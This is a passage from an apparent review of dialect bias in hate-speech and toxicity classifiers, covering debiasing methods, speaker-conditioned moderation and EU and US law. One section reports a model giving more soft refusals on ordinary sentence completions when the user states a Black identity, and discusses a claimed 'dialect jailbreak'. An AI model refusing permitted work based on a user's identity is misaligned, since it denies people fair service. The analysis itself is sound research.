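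Some of those labels are probably wrong, as the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) concludes from Sap and colleagues' priming experiment. A classifier that reproduced skewed labels perfectly would still be biased, and correcting the bias would lower its score on any test that used the same labels.

### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to train a classifier that could not detect whether a tweet was in AAE. In their system, an encoder turns the tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier predicts toxicity from those numbers, and a second, called the adversary, predicts from them whether the tweet is in AAE.

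They first trained the encoder and the toxicity classifier in the usual way. Then they alternated between training the adversary to recognise AAE and training the other two parts to minimise

$$\alpha \, L\big(C(H(x)), y\big) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(D(H(x)), 0.5\big)$$

H(x) is the encoder's output for tweet x, C is the toxicity prediction, y is the annotators' label, D is the adversary's estimated probability that the tweet is AAE, and L is the loss. The first term falls when the toxicity prediction matches the label. The second term falls as D approaches 0.5, a coin toss. When D is 0.9, the second term is −½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1, or 1.20. It reaches its minimum of 0.69 when D is 0.5.

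These two objectives conflict. When annotators call most AAE tweets toxic, dialect helps to predict the label, so an encoder that removes it predicts the label less accurately. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which made hiding the dialect count 19 times as much as getting the label right. Even so, the adversary's accuracy fell by at most about 10 percentage points. When they trained further, the toxicity classifier's accuracy dropped sharply.

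The table shows how often the system wrongly classified AAE tweets as abusive or offensive. Xia and colleagues took the 20,000 ordinary tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' dataset and assumed that all of them were harmless.

| Training tweets | Tested on | Usual training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta's | AAE tweets from the same collection | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta's | ordinary AAE tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
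| Davidson's | AAE tweets from the same collection | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson's | ordinary AAE tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With Founta's tweets, the method modestly improved results on both tests, and overall accuracy fell by less than one point. With Davidson's tweets, it made results slightly worse. Xia and colleagues blame the test set, in which annotators had labelled only 49 AAE tweets harmless. (The published rates fit 62 and 69 errors out of 162 tweets, so most of those tweets must have been labelled hateful rather than harmless.) But a small test set doesn't explain why the method also failed to improve results on the 20,000 ordinary tweets. The training tweets are a more likely cause, because they have the same shortage of harmless AAE.

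### Weighting tweets by their phrases

Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, did not use a dialect detector during training. They weighted the training tweets, much as Zhang and colleagues weighted comments with identity terms, so that no two-word phrase would be a strong clue to a label. For a phrase j and a class c, such as "offensive", they calculated

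$$b_j^c = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_j,\; y_i = c} (1 + \alpha_i)}{\sum_{i \in T_j} (1 + \alpha_i)}$$

T_j is the set of tweets containing the phrase, y_i is the label of tweet i, and α_i is that tweet's extra weight. The result is the weighted share of those tweets that belong to the class. A program then set the extra weights to make each phrase's largest share across classes as small as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

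Suppose a phrase appears in nine offensive tweets and one harmless one. Without extra weights, its share for "offensive" is 0.9. If the harmless tweet gets an extra weight of 8, it counts as nine tweets and the share falls to 0.5. Reweighting in this way gives one annotated tweet a lot of influence. It also cannot help with a phrase that appears only in offensive tweets, because the phrase's share is 1 whatever the weights.

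Mozafari and colleagues trained BERT with and without the weights, once on Davidson's tweets and once on two of Waseem's collections combined. They then applied each classifier to 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from outside the training data. The table gives the average probability each classifier assigned to each class.

| Training tweets | Class | AAE, before | White-aligned, before | AAE, after | White-aligned, after |
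|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | offensive | 36.0% | 14.3% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Davidson's | hate speech | 5.8% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Waseem's | racism | 4.9% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Waseem's | sexism | 16.2% | 5.5% | 23.6% | 9.2% |

(The 36.0% and 23.6% follow from the published ratios between the groups.)

For the "offensive" class, the gap between the AAE and white-aligned averages fell from about 22 percentage points to 9. The paper also counts the result for sexism as an improvement, because the AAE average fell from 2.9 times the white-aligned average to 2.6 times. But both averages rose, and the gap widened from about 11 points to 14. A platform using this classifier would probably label AAE writers' posts as sexist more often than before, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of success.

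F1 fell from 91 to 86 on Davidson's tweets and from 81 to 78 on Waseem's. Some loss was inevitable because the test tweets came from the same collections as the training tweets, and the same phrases went with the same labels. A classifier that relies less on those phrases will score lower on such a test even if it makes fewer mistakes elsewhere.

### A specialist classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues added a specialist classifier trained on much more African American English (AAE), rather than making one classifier ignore the dialect. A general BERT classifier checks every tweet first. If it flags a tweet that the dialect detector rates at least 60% likely to be AAE, the specialist's label is final. The specialist is also a version of BERT, trained further on unlabelled AAE tweets and then on the labelled AAE tweets from the toxicity collections. Because it receives only flagged tweets,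 it can remove flags but not add them.

This system wrongly flagged 27.7% of harmless AAE tweets across four collections combined, compared with 30.0% for BERT alone, and F1 was almost the same (0.887 for the system and 0.890 for BERT). The published rates imply that the test set had only 26 harmless AAE tweets, so the system wrongly flagged an average of 7.2 tweets and BERT 7.8. On Founta's tweets, which supplied 17 harmless AAE tweets for the test, the averages were about 3.1 for the system and 3.9 for BERT.

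Halevy and colleagues recognised that they had few harmless AAE tweets, so they also compared how often each system flagged AAE tweets and other tweets, regardless of label. On the combined collections, BERT alone was 2.85 times as likely to flag an AAE tweet as another tweet. With the specialist, the ratio was 2.78. They call the reduction in bias substantial, but these figures suggest it was small, as one would expect given that the specialist learned what counts as toxic from the same skewed labels.

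The specialist had a much larger effect when the task was to detect only hate speech. The false positive rate for AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the share of hateful AAE tweets that the system missed rose from 52% to 80%.

Sending tweets to a specialist also makes the filter depend on the dialect detector. In the combined test, the general classifier correctly flagged two tweets that attacked Black people, one of them apparently in mock AAE. The detector labeled both as AAE, and the specialist did not flag them. Anyone who learned how the system worked could try to evade it by imitating the dialect.

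Halevy and colleagues also tested two older methods. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, which limits how much a model relies on listed words, slightly reduced false alarms on AAE in some tests but increased them on the combined datasets. MinDiff, which penalises differences in scores between AAE tweets and other tweets, often produced a useless classifier, and its average F1 on the combined datasets was 0.23.

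### Filtering the data or correcting the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, by Zhou, Sap and colleagues, has the widest comparison of repairs for dialect bias. It uses Founta's tweets and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. One repair reduces the influence of tweets whose labels the dialect alone can predict. The team first trained a small model that received only the dialect detector's estimates, never the words. They then trained RoBERTa in combination with it:

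$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x) \log b\big)$$

Here p is RoBERTa's prediction, b is the small model's and g(x) is the weight given to the small model for tweet x. Suppose g is 1 and the small model gives an AAE tweet a 0.9 probability of being toxic. If RoBERTa gives it 0.5, the combined probability is 0.9. If annotators labelled the tweet toxic, the combined probability is already close to the label, so RoBERTa learns little from it. If they labelled it harmless, RoBERTa has to give it a 0.9 probability of being harmless just to bring the combined probability of toxicity down to 0.5. After training, the team discarded the small model and used RoBERTa alone.

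The other methods keep a third of the training tweets, on the theory that the easiest ones teach a model to rely on superficial clues. AFLite discards tweets that simple classifiers consistently get right. DataMaps sorts tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard groups by how confidently and consistently a model predicts their labels during training.

The results were mostly disappointing, so Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets into standard English, using four of Spears's sentence pairs as examples. They changed a tweet's label to harmless if annotators had labelled it toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%. They then trained RoBERTa on the original tweets with the new labels.

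The last two columns of the table come from a sample of 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. These tweets have no toxicity labels.

| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | F1 | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.8% | 92.3 | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Combined with the dialect model | 16.1% | 92.3 | 7.5% | 12.6% |
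| Random third | 16.7% | 92.2 | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 91.9 | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous third | 16.0% | 92.5 | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| DataMaps, hard third | 13.7% | 92.6 | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| DataMaps, easy third | 19.5% | 91.9 | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| AAE tweets relabelled | 12.7% | 91.6 | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Training with the dialect model hardly helped. AFLite weakened the correlation between AAE and toxic labels in the training data from 0.41 to 0.36, but the classifier trained on the filtered data wrongly flagged just as much AAE. Only training on the hard third clearly reduced the false positive rate for AAE, by 19%. It also reduced wrongful flags on tweets with ordinary names of minority groups by 39%, which fits the view that dialect bias is harder to correct than identity-term bias. On the tweets by authors of known race, training on the hard third lowered the rates for both groups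 but left the gap almost unchanged.

On Davidson's tweets the filters were no use at all, because 99.7% of the "easy" tweets were toxic.

Relabelling did best on both tests, although it changed only 12% of the toxic AAE labels and left a correlation of 0.35 in the data. Correct labels on particular tweets seem to help a classifier more than a weaker statistical link overall. However, the improvement on outside tweets may rest on few examples. If the 12,000 tweets matched the mix of people in the survey, only about 1,100 were by African Americans, and the drop from 12.6% to 10.6% is about 22 tweets.

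### Objections to translation

Relabelling assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label, which is reasonable only if the translation keeps the meaning. GPT-3 changed "That [n-word] needs anger management" to "That guy needs anger management", removing the one word whose offensiveness was in question. The translation loses the familiarity if a friend wrote the tweet, or the insult if a hostile stranger did. In the second case, relabelling would teach the classifier to treat a slur as non-toxic.

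The method also keeps any mistakes that the classifier makes in standard English. One tweet used a swear word to tell somebody to take a day off. The translation kept the swear word and the classifier rated it toxic, so the tweet stayed labeled as toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 changes were wrong in the researchers' own judgment.

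Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration and strongly advise against using the method in practice. They note that GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and could add toxic content. They recommend having people write the translations and having AAE speakers or experts do the annotation.

Better translations would not remove the objection that the method makes standard English the measure of what is acceptable. An AAE phrase passes if its standard equivalent does, so a friendly expression with no close equivalent is at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues avoid the term "standard American English" because they think no dialect should be treated as the standard, but their procedure effectively treats one that way. Some newer systems go further and translate a user's AAE before a language model processes it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues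 that this erases the dialect instead of reducing the bias against it. That objection applies less to relabelling, which changes only the labels, so the classifier still learns from AAE as people wrote it.

### Newer methods

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, published in July 2026, tests a method that requires neither translating the user's text nor retraining the model. It addresses a different bias, the tendency of language models to continue AAE text in standard English. The researchers gave six open models the start of a tweet and asked whether an AAE or a standard English continuation fitted better. When the start was in AAE, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation only 39% of the time.

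Their method, activation steering, changes the numbers that a model computes as it reads. They ran 7,000 AAE tweets and their standard English translations through each model, subtracted the numbers for the translation from those for the original, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction, v, that points from standard English towards AAE. They then identified the four layers of the model that most affected its preference and changed each layer's numbers, h, while the model ran:

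$$h' = h + \beta w v$$

β sets the overall strength, and w gives more influence to the layers that matter most. Steering raised the share of AAE continuations after an AAE opening by 18 to 24 percentage points, to 58% for Phi-4. After an opening in standard English, the share of matching continuations changed by at most three points.

None of this tests moderation. The closest experiment had the models label the sentiment of each tweet and its translation as positive, negative or neutral. Phi-4 gave both versions the same label 86% of the time with steering and 74% without it, but that shared label could still be wrong. Steering could even raise a moderator's toxicity scores, because it makes the model's internal numbers more like those for AAE, which the model may associate with rudeness.

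The two biases may also have different causes. The models' preference for standard English appeared with all four kinds of AAE grammar that the researchers examined, and was strongest for constructions such as "ain't nobody". Harris and colleagues found that grammar had hardly any effect on toxicity classifiers, which reacted mainly to swear words.

Kim and colleagues tried to repair a safety filter by retraining a classifier of the same design as NSFW-T, the small filter for image prompts that flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in standard English. They divided the training prompts into 12 groups, one for harmless and one for harmful prompts in each of six varieties of English, and sampled equally from each group. They report that this balanced training removed the penalty for dialect. Giving extra priority to whichever group had the worst results added little further benefit.

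This worked better than earlier repairs on tweets, probably because the labels were different. Each AAE prompt was a translation of a standard English one and kept its label, so the data included plenty of harmless AAE, and no annotator had labeled the AAE text itself. But GPT-5.4 wrote the AAE prompts for both training and testing, so the filter may have learned only GPT-5.4's version of the dialect. A developer could balance a guard model's training data in the same way, but results from one small classifier don't establish how well that would work. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports a similar benefit from dialect-aware training in emotion-detection models, which had too often labeled AAE as angry.

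### How much of the gap the repairs closed

The table compares results from the three tweet studies that tested their methods on tweets from outside the training collections. For adversarial training, it shows the change in the share of ordinary AAE tweets flagged. For the other methods, it shows the change in the gap between AAE and white-aligned tweets, or between African American and white authors.

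| Repair | Training tweets | Change on outside tweets | Change in F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Founta's | 13% fewer AAE tweets flagged | +0.7 |
| Adversarial training | Davidson's | 3% more AAE tweets flagged | +0.9 |
| Weighting, "offensive" | Davidson's | gap 60% smaller | −5 |
| Weighting, "sexism" | Waseem's | gap 34% larger | −3 |
| Combined with the dialect model | Founta's | gap 6% smaller | −0.1 |
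| DataMaps, hard third | Founta's | gap 1% smaller | +0.3 |
| Relabelling | Founta's | gap 32% smaller | −0.7 |

Weighting produced the largest improvement but also the largest loss of accuracy, and it failed on a different dataset. Relabelling closed about a third of the gap with little apparent downside. Neither result shows how much abuse in AAE the repaired classifier would miss, because the outside tweets have no toxicity labels. The gap can shrink because a classifier has learned the dialect or because it flags less of everything written in it, as happened with hate speech in Halevy and colleagues' specialist classifier.

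The F1 scores don't settle this either, since they depend on labels from the same annotators whose judgements the repairs are meant to correct. Halevy and colleagues read the 17 AAE tweets that their system got wrong in one run on the combined collections. Ten were tweets labelled toxic that the system had passed, and the researchers thought five of those were harmless. If that is typical, the scores understate what the repairs achieve. But the researchers were reviewing their own system's mistakes, and seeing its predictions may have influenced them much as being told the dialect influenced crowdworkers.

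## Should a filter take account of who is speaking?

Weighting, relabelling and specialist classifiers all work from the text alone. A filter could also use information about the author. Let f(x) be a text-only filter's verdict on a text x, with 1 for a flag and 0 for none. This verdict is the same whoever posts x. A filter that conditions on the speaker gives a verdict f(x, a), where a is the author's group, and for some texts

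$$f(x, a) \neq f(x, a')$$

The same words then stay up for one author and come down for another.

A filter can treat dialects differently without going that far. Halevy and colleagues' specialist classifier relied on an estimate of dialect made from the tweet itself, so two people who posted the same tweet would get the same verdict. The mildest version is a separate threshold for each language, which few people would object to. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), which describes a system for detecting reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian, lists "language-specific decision boundaries" among its keywords.

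### What separate thresholds can equalise

The simplest way to take the speaker into account is to keep one score s(x) and flag a post when s(x) is above a threshold t_a that depends on the author's group. If the classifier's only fault is that it adds 0.2 to every score in group B, thresholds of 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B fully correct for it and give both groups the same error rates.

Raising the threshold for group B works less well if the classifier is also worse at telling that group's harmless posts from its toxic ones. On the invented platform described earlier, the filter wrongly flags 5% of group A's harmless posts and 15% of group B's. The last column shows the results with a higher threshold for group B, assuming that the scores of its harmless and toxic posts follow bell curves of equal width.

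| | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged, of 9,500 | 475 | 1,425 | 475 |
| Toxic posts caught, of 500 | 450 | 450 | 375 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 24% | 44% |

The higher threshold equalises the false positive rates. It lets through 950 more harmless posts and 75 more toxic ones. If group B's members mostly talk to each other, they will also read most of those 75 toxic posts.

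Another conflict arises when one group writes more toxic posts than another. Let p be the share of a group's posts that are toxic, TPR the share of toxic posts caught, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the share of flags that are correct. Then

$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{TPR}{FPR}$$

Suppose a filter catches 90% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in each of two groups. If 5% of the first group's posts are toxic, 49% of the flags on its posts are correct. If 10% of the second group's posts are toxic, 67% of the flags on its posts are correct. To make flags equally reliable while still catching 90% of toxic posts in both groups, the platform would have to cut the first group's false positive rate to 2.4% while the second group's stayed at 5%.

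The same holds for scores. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 70% of the posts that score 0.7 are toxic, and so on for every score. A group's average score then equals its share of toxic posts:

$$p = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

where m₁ is the average score of its toxic posts and m₀ that of its harmless ones. If two groups have different values of p but the same m₁ and m₀, both equations can hold only when m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, which means that the classifier never makes a mistake. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved this in 2016.

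A platform therefore has to choose which measure to equalise across groups. The false positive rate seems the better choice for addressing wrongful flags, because it is the chance that a harmless post gets flagged. But all these measures depend on the labels, so thresholds based on them would reproduce any mistakes that annotators made about AAE.

Anyone checking a text-only filter for bias still needs information about authors, because they can't calculate a group's false positive rate without knowing which posts came from that group. A platform can get this information from volunteers without using it to classify posts.

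### When the author changes the meaning

Under both philosophical accounts of reclaimed slurs, the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and contemptuous from another. Suppose that a short post with a slur is harmful 80% of the time when an outsider writes it and 20% of the time when an in-group member does, and that each group writes half of these posts. A text-only filter will be wrong about half of them, whether it flags them all or passes them all. A filter with reliable information about the author could flag only the outsiders' posts, and would then be wrong about 20% of all the posts. If it instead guessed the author's group and was right 75% of the time, it would be wrong about 35%.

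The strongest argument against considering who is speaking is that the text alone is often enough to judge a post, as it was in several of the cases where Meta wrongly removed slurs. Members of the same group also disagree about reclaimed slurs, so many decisions would still be disputed even if the filter knew the author's group.

Advocates of considering the speaker can also cite crowdworkers who rated AAE tweets less offensive when told the dialect or the author's race. But if the accompanying explanation of AAE changed the ratings, a developer could include that explanation in a text-only moderation model's prompt without adding any information about the author.

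Blind rules can also have very unequal effects, as Facebook's race-blind rules did and a ban on the n-word would. A platform can respond by changing the rule for everybody, as Facebook did when it began to rank attacks by likely harm. Its software then needed to identify who was being attacked, but not who was speaking. But this would work poorly for the n-word, because a softer rule for everyone would also protect people who use it as an insult.

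### What biographies added in MultiPRIDE

If the author matters this much, giving a classifier information about the author should help. Nineteen teams could test this in MultiPRIDE, a competition at EVALITA, which is an evaluation campaign for language software for Italian. The organisers, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, compiled 4,983 social media posts containing LGBTQ+ terms, many of them slurs (*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, 2026). Five native speakers judged whether each post used the term in a reclaimed way, and the majority decided the label.

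Teams could enter systems that used only the text and, for Italian and Spanish, systems that also used the author's profile biography. The table covers the entries that the organisers scored both with and without the biography, including their own baseline. F1 is the average for reclaimed and other uses.

| | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Entries scored both ways | 15 | 9 |
| Better with the biography | 6 | 3 |
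| Worse with the biography | 9 | 6 |
| Median change in F1 | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Largest gain | +0.034 | +0.029 |
| Largest loss | −0.113 | −0.155 |
| Best F1 of any entry, text only | 0.898 | 0.778 |
| Best F1 of any entry, with biography | 0.902 | 0.738 |

The organisers had expected biographies to help, as information about authors had in an earlier EVALITA task. The team with the largest losses blamed biographies such as "Music lover" and "Madrid", which don't indicate the author's group. Another team found that adding the biography diluted the clues in the post. A third had trained a small language model on text without emoji, and the model performed poorly on biographies because they contained so many emoji.

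This is good evidence that pasting a biography into a classifier's input does little, but weaker evidence that the speaker doesn't matter. Most people do not state their sexuality in a profile, so many of the systems' inputs contained no information about it. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find more reclaimed uses. Such posts already suggest a friendly speaker, so a biography adds less than it would to a slur without that context.

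English was the hardest language, but its data had no biographies, so nobody could test whether biographies help there. The best English entry had an F1 of 0.64. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes a text-only system whose F1 for reclaimed uses was 0.81 in Italian and 0.31 in English. Part of the difficulty lies in the labels, since annotators agreed least in English. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 in Italian, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.16 in English.

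### Guessing an author's group

Most users do not tell a platform their race or sexuality, so a filter that needs this information would usually have to guess. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tried this by having the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether each tweet and biography suggested that the user belonged to or sided with the LGBTQ+ community. It applied this label to about 40% of the users in each language, although only 19% of the Italian tweets and 15% of the Spanish ones used a term in a reclaimed way. A smaller model trained to reproduce these labels matched them 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish.

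The team combined this model's internal numbers, h_user, with those of a model trained to detect reclaimed slurs, h_text:

$$h = g \odot h_{\text{text}} + (1-g) \odot h_{\text{user}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists number by number. The weights g lie between 0 and 1, and the system calculates them for each tweet, so it can use the guess about the author for some tweets and ignore it for others. On the development data, F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler classifier. Both differences could be due to chance. The simpler classifier also received the biographies, so the experiment tests only the guess about affiliation, which brought no measurable benefit.

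Guesses about who belongs to a group would be much less reliable across a whole platform. Suppose that 5% of users belong to the group and that a model correctly classifies 75% of members and 75% of non-members. It would label 27.5% of all users as members, but only about 14% of those would be members.

Correct guesses about a user's identity may do more harm than wrong ones. A record of which users are probably gay could leak, or a government that punishes homosexuality could demand it. The filter's decisions could also expose people. If a platform suspends most users for a certain slur but lets one user post it daily, observers can infer how it has classified that user. Tedeschini and Fasulo state in the notes to their code that they do not endorse using it to identify or expose anyone. They used the labels only in training and present them as clues in a text rather than facts about a person.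 But a company that ran such a system would still be calculating something close to each author's sexuality.

A platform could avoid guessing who is speaking by relying only on what users volunteer, either in public biographies or through a setting for people who want their identity taken into account. But the filter would then treat people who have not come out as outsiders, and a harasser could easily write "gay" in a biography. Punishing false claims would require the platform to investigate whether somebody is really gay.

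A filter that responds to dialect has a similar weakness, since outsiders can imitate AAE. But it avoids storing a label for each person, and because it responds to how someone is writing at that moment, it suits speakers who switch between AAE and standard English better than a fixed racial category does.

### What models do with a stated identity

A model may use a speaker's identity badly even when the information it has about that identity is correct. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, gave four open models the same utterances with different supposed speakers. The models were far more likely to call an utterance "very offensive" when the prompt attributed it to a Black person.

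Advocates of conditioning want the opposite. Dorn and colleagues got better results from two of three models, probably because their definition of harm specified how to use the speaker's identity. Without that guidance, a model may rely on its associations with the group. An operator who wants to condition on the speaker should therefore first compare verdicts with and without the identity.

A user's identity can change a model's behaviour even when it is irrelevant to the task. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Google's Gemma-3-12B was asked to complete 2,201 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography but gave the instruction in standard English, AAE or Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. A soft refusal is an answer that evades the task, usually by asking for the full prompt.

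| Prompt | Soft refusals | Outright refusals, of 2,201 |
|---|---|---|
| Biography: Black | 28.6% | 7 |
| Biography: White | 20.0% | 15 |
| Biography: Singaporean | 18.5% | 6 |
| No biography, AAE | 5.3% | 3 |
| No biography, standard English | 4.3% | 5 |
| No biography, Singlish | 0.7% | 2 |

The table doesn't support the paper's description of the low rate for AAE as a "dialect jailbreak", in which the dialect gets past the model's safety training. Prompts in standard English without a biography had an even lower rate, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Most of the difference between 28.6% and 5.3% comes from adding a biography at all, since even the White biography raised soft refusals by about 16 percentage points.

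The 8.6-point gap between the Black and White biographies is better evidence of bias, because they differ by one word. The result is still narrow. Each condition used one fixed wording for all 2,201 prompts, so the AAE figure describes the effect of one sentence, which the researchers wrote with a language model's help. The other model in the study, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. Gemma was completing sentences, not moderating posts. The finding matters most for chatbots that remember what users say about themselves, because one remark could affect many later answers.

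Some models take the author into account when they moderate. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, created 210,000 mock screenshots of posts that varied in author identity, slurs, swearing, topic and engagement figures. He showed pairs to 1,854 American adults and to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Each person and model had to choose the post more likely to break a content policy.

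People took about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts used the same slur or neither used one, and all three models wrote much more reasoning. Only Gemini's reasoning could be inspected. When the posts were equally offensive, it typically concluded that both broke the policy and then looked for another difference, which was sometimes the author's identity.

Identity can thus act as a tie-breaker, but Davidson measured effort, not how often identity changed a choice or in whose favour. The written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer. The experiment forced a choice between two posts, whereas a moderator who judges one post at a time does not face such ties.

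### Equal words and the law

Many people would object to a filter that considers who is speaking, even if it worked perfectly. A reader hurt by the n-word may not know or care who wrote it. A rule that depends only on words is also easier to explain and check. The best reply is that a platform can have one rule for everybody, such as a ban on expressing contempt, and treat the author's identity as evidence of whether a post breaks it. Moderators already do something similar when they allow "I'll kill you" between friends playing a game. But they can judge a friendship by how two people behave, whereas using race or sexuality as evidence means presuming the same thing about everyone in a group.

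European law makes this kind of evidence hard to collect. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" or concerning a person's sex life or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban covers data that reveal sexual orientation only indirectly, such as a partner's name. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct and whatever the company's aim. Article 9 would therefore apply to a platform's estimate of a user's sexuality, even if the platform called it only a contextual clue.

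The two most relevant exceptions are explicit consent, which would suit a voluntary setting, and data that a person has "manifestly made public". The second may cover a statement in a public biography but would not obviously cover a guess from someone's tweets. It is less clear whether a dialect estimate reveals racial origin, since dialect and race often don't match. The risk that it does is greater for a detector like Blodgett and colleagues', which learned its categories from the racial make-up of neighbourhoods.

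Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and with due regard to users' fundamental rights. The article refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, language and sexual orientation. One user could cite this prohibition against a filter that wrongly flags one dialect more often, and another could cite it against a filter that applies a different threshold to each race. The article gives no rule for deciding between these claims. Article 14(1) requires companies to describe their moderation tools in their terms, including any algorithmic decisions, so a platform could not lawfully hide the fact that its filter takes account of who is speaking.

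Discrimination law in the United States only partly covers platforms. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, not private companies. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in public accommodations such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, but federal courts have mostly limited it to physical places. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts whatever their race, and users have contracts with platforms.

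Section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, so a text-only filter that happens to flag more posts by Black users is hard to challenge. A threshold that openly depends on race would be much easier to challenge. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from many lawsuits over what they publish or remove, has also defeated some discrimination claims. State laws can go further. California's Unruh Act covers online businesses and bans discrimination based on sexual orientation, though it too generally requires intent.

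In both legal systems, then, a company takes a clearer legal risk by acting on a user's race than by running a text-only filter with unequal errors. Under European law, users at least have arguments against those errors.

### Using context without a group label

The surrounding conversation can give a filter some of the information that a group label would. If two people have exchanged friendly messages for years, a slur between them is probably a joke, and a filter can take that into account without a record of their race. According to Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues, earlier research on pandemic-related hate speech in Spanish found that adding conversation threads or topic information could raise F1 by up to 5.5 points. This approach helps less with a first message to a stranger, and it requires software to process more of people's conversations.

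Background knowledge is a different kind of context. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had a language model write background notes for each post and gave them to a classifier along with the text. F1 rose by up to 3 points on the tweets in *Latent Hatred* and up to 6 on misogynous memes. Such notes could explain a coded phrase or a news event, but they can't show whether the author is a friend or a stranger.

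A community can also set its own rules. A forum for drag performers could allow certain slurs for everyone who posts there, and its members would judge newcomers by how they behave. The software would need to identify the forum, not the author. This fits the idea that a reclaimed slur belongs to a particular setting. Prompted moderators make such rules easier to write, though Chance and Chang found that models follow them unreliably. Local rules can also entrench a local majority. On the platform for neighbours that Lee studied, users disproportionately flagged posts about racism.

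Another option is to let readers choose what to filter. The social network Bluesky lets users subscribe to labelling services and decide whether to hide posts with a given label, see a warning or ignore the label. Someone who never wants to see the n-word can hide it without removing it from other people's conversations. This works well for differences in taste but not for threats or incitement, because hiding a threat from its target doesn't stop anyone else from acting on it. Most people also keep the default settings, so somebody still has to choose those.

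Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in a 2022 paper of that name, takes account of who is judging a comment instead of who is speaking. Their model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment, using the text and what the annotator has disclosed about themselves. The operator then decides what kinds of people should sit on a simulated jury, and the system combines the predicted ratings of annotators who fit that description.

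Suppose the model predicts that every gay annotator would give a comment a toxicity rating of 1 and everyone else would give it a 3, and that the site flags comments with an average above 2. A jury of twelve with two gay members averages 2.7, so the site flags the comment. With eight gay members, the average is 1.7 and the comment stays up. When Gordon and colleagues asked online community moderators to choose juries, the moderators' choices changed 14% of the verdicts.

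Choosing a jury of annotators makes an operator state openly whose judgement counts, which a majority vote among anonymous crowdworkers conceals. This method needs no information about the author, but it does need sensitive information about annotators, and the model could stereotype them if it relies too heavily on their group. A jury can bring a filter closer to a community's standards, but because it gives identical texts identical verdicts, it can't distinguish a slur used by a friend from the same slur used by a stranger.

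Of these options, only an appeal to a human reviewer lets the author explain what a word meant, and it doesn't require software to guess anyone's sexuality. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to offer a complaints system and forbids them to decide complaints by automated means alone.

However, an appeal can correct a wrongful flag only after the flag has done harm, and only if the author files one. Some authors will choose to lose a post rather than tell a stranger at a technology company that they are gay. If authors appeal one in ten of group B's 1,425 wrongful flags and reviewers restore 80% of those posts, 114 come back, and the false positive rate falls from 15% to 13.8%.
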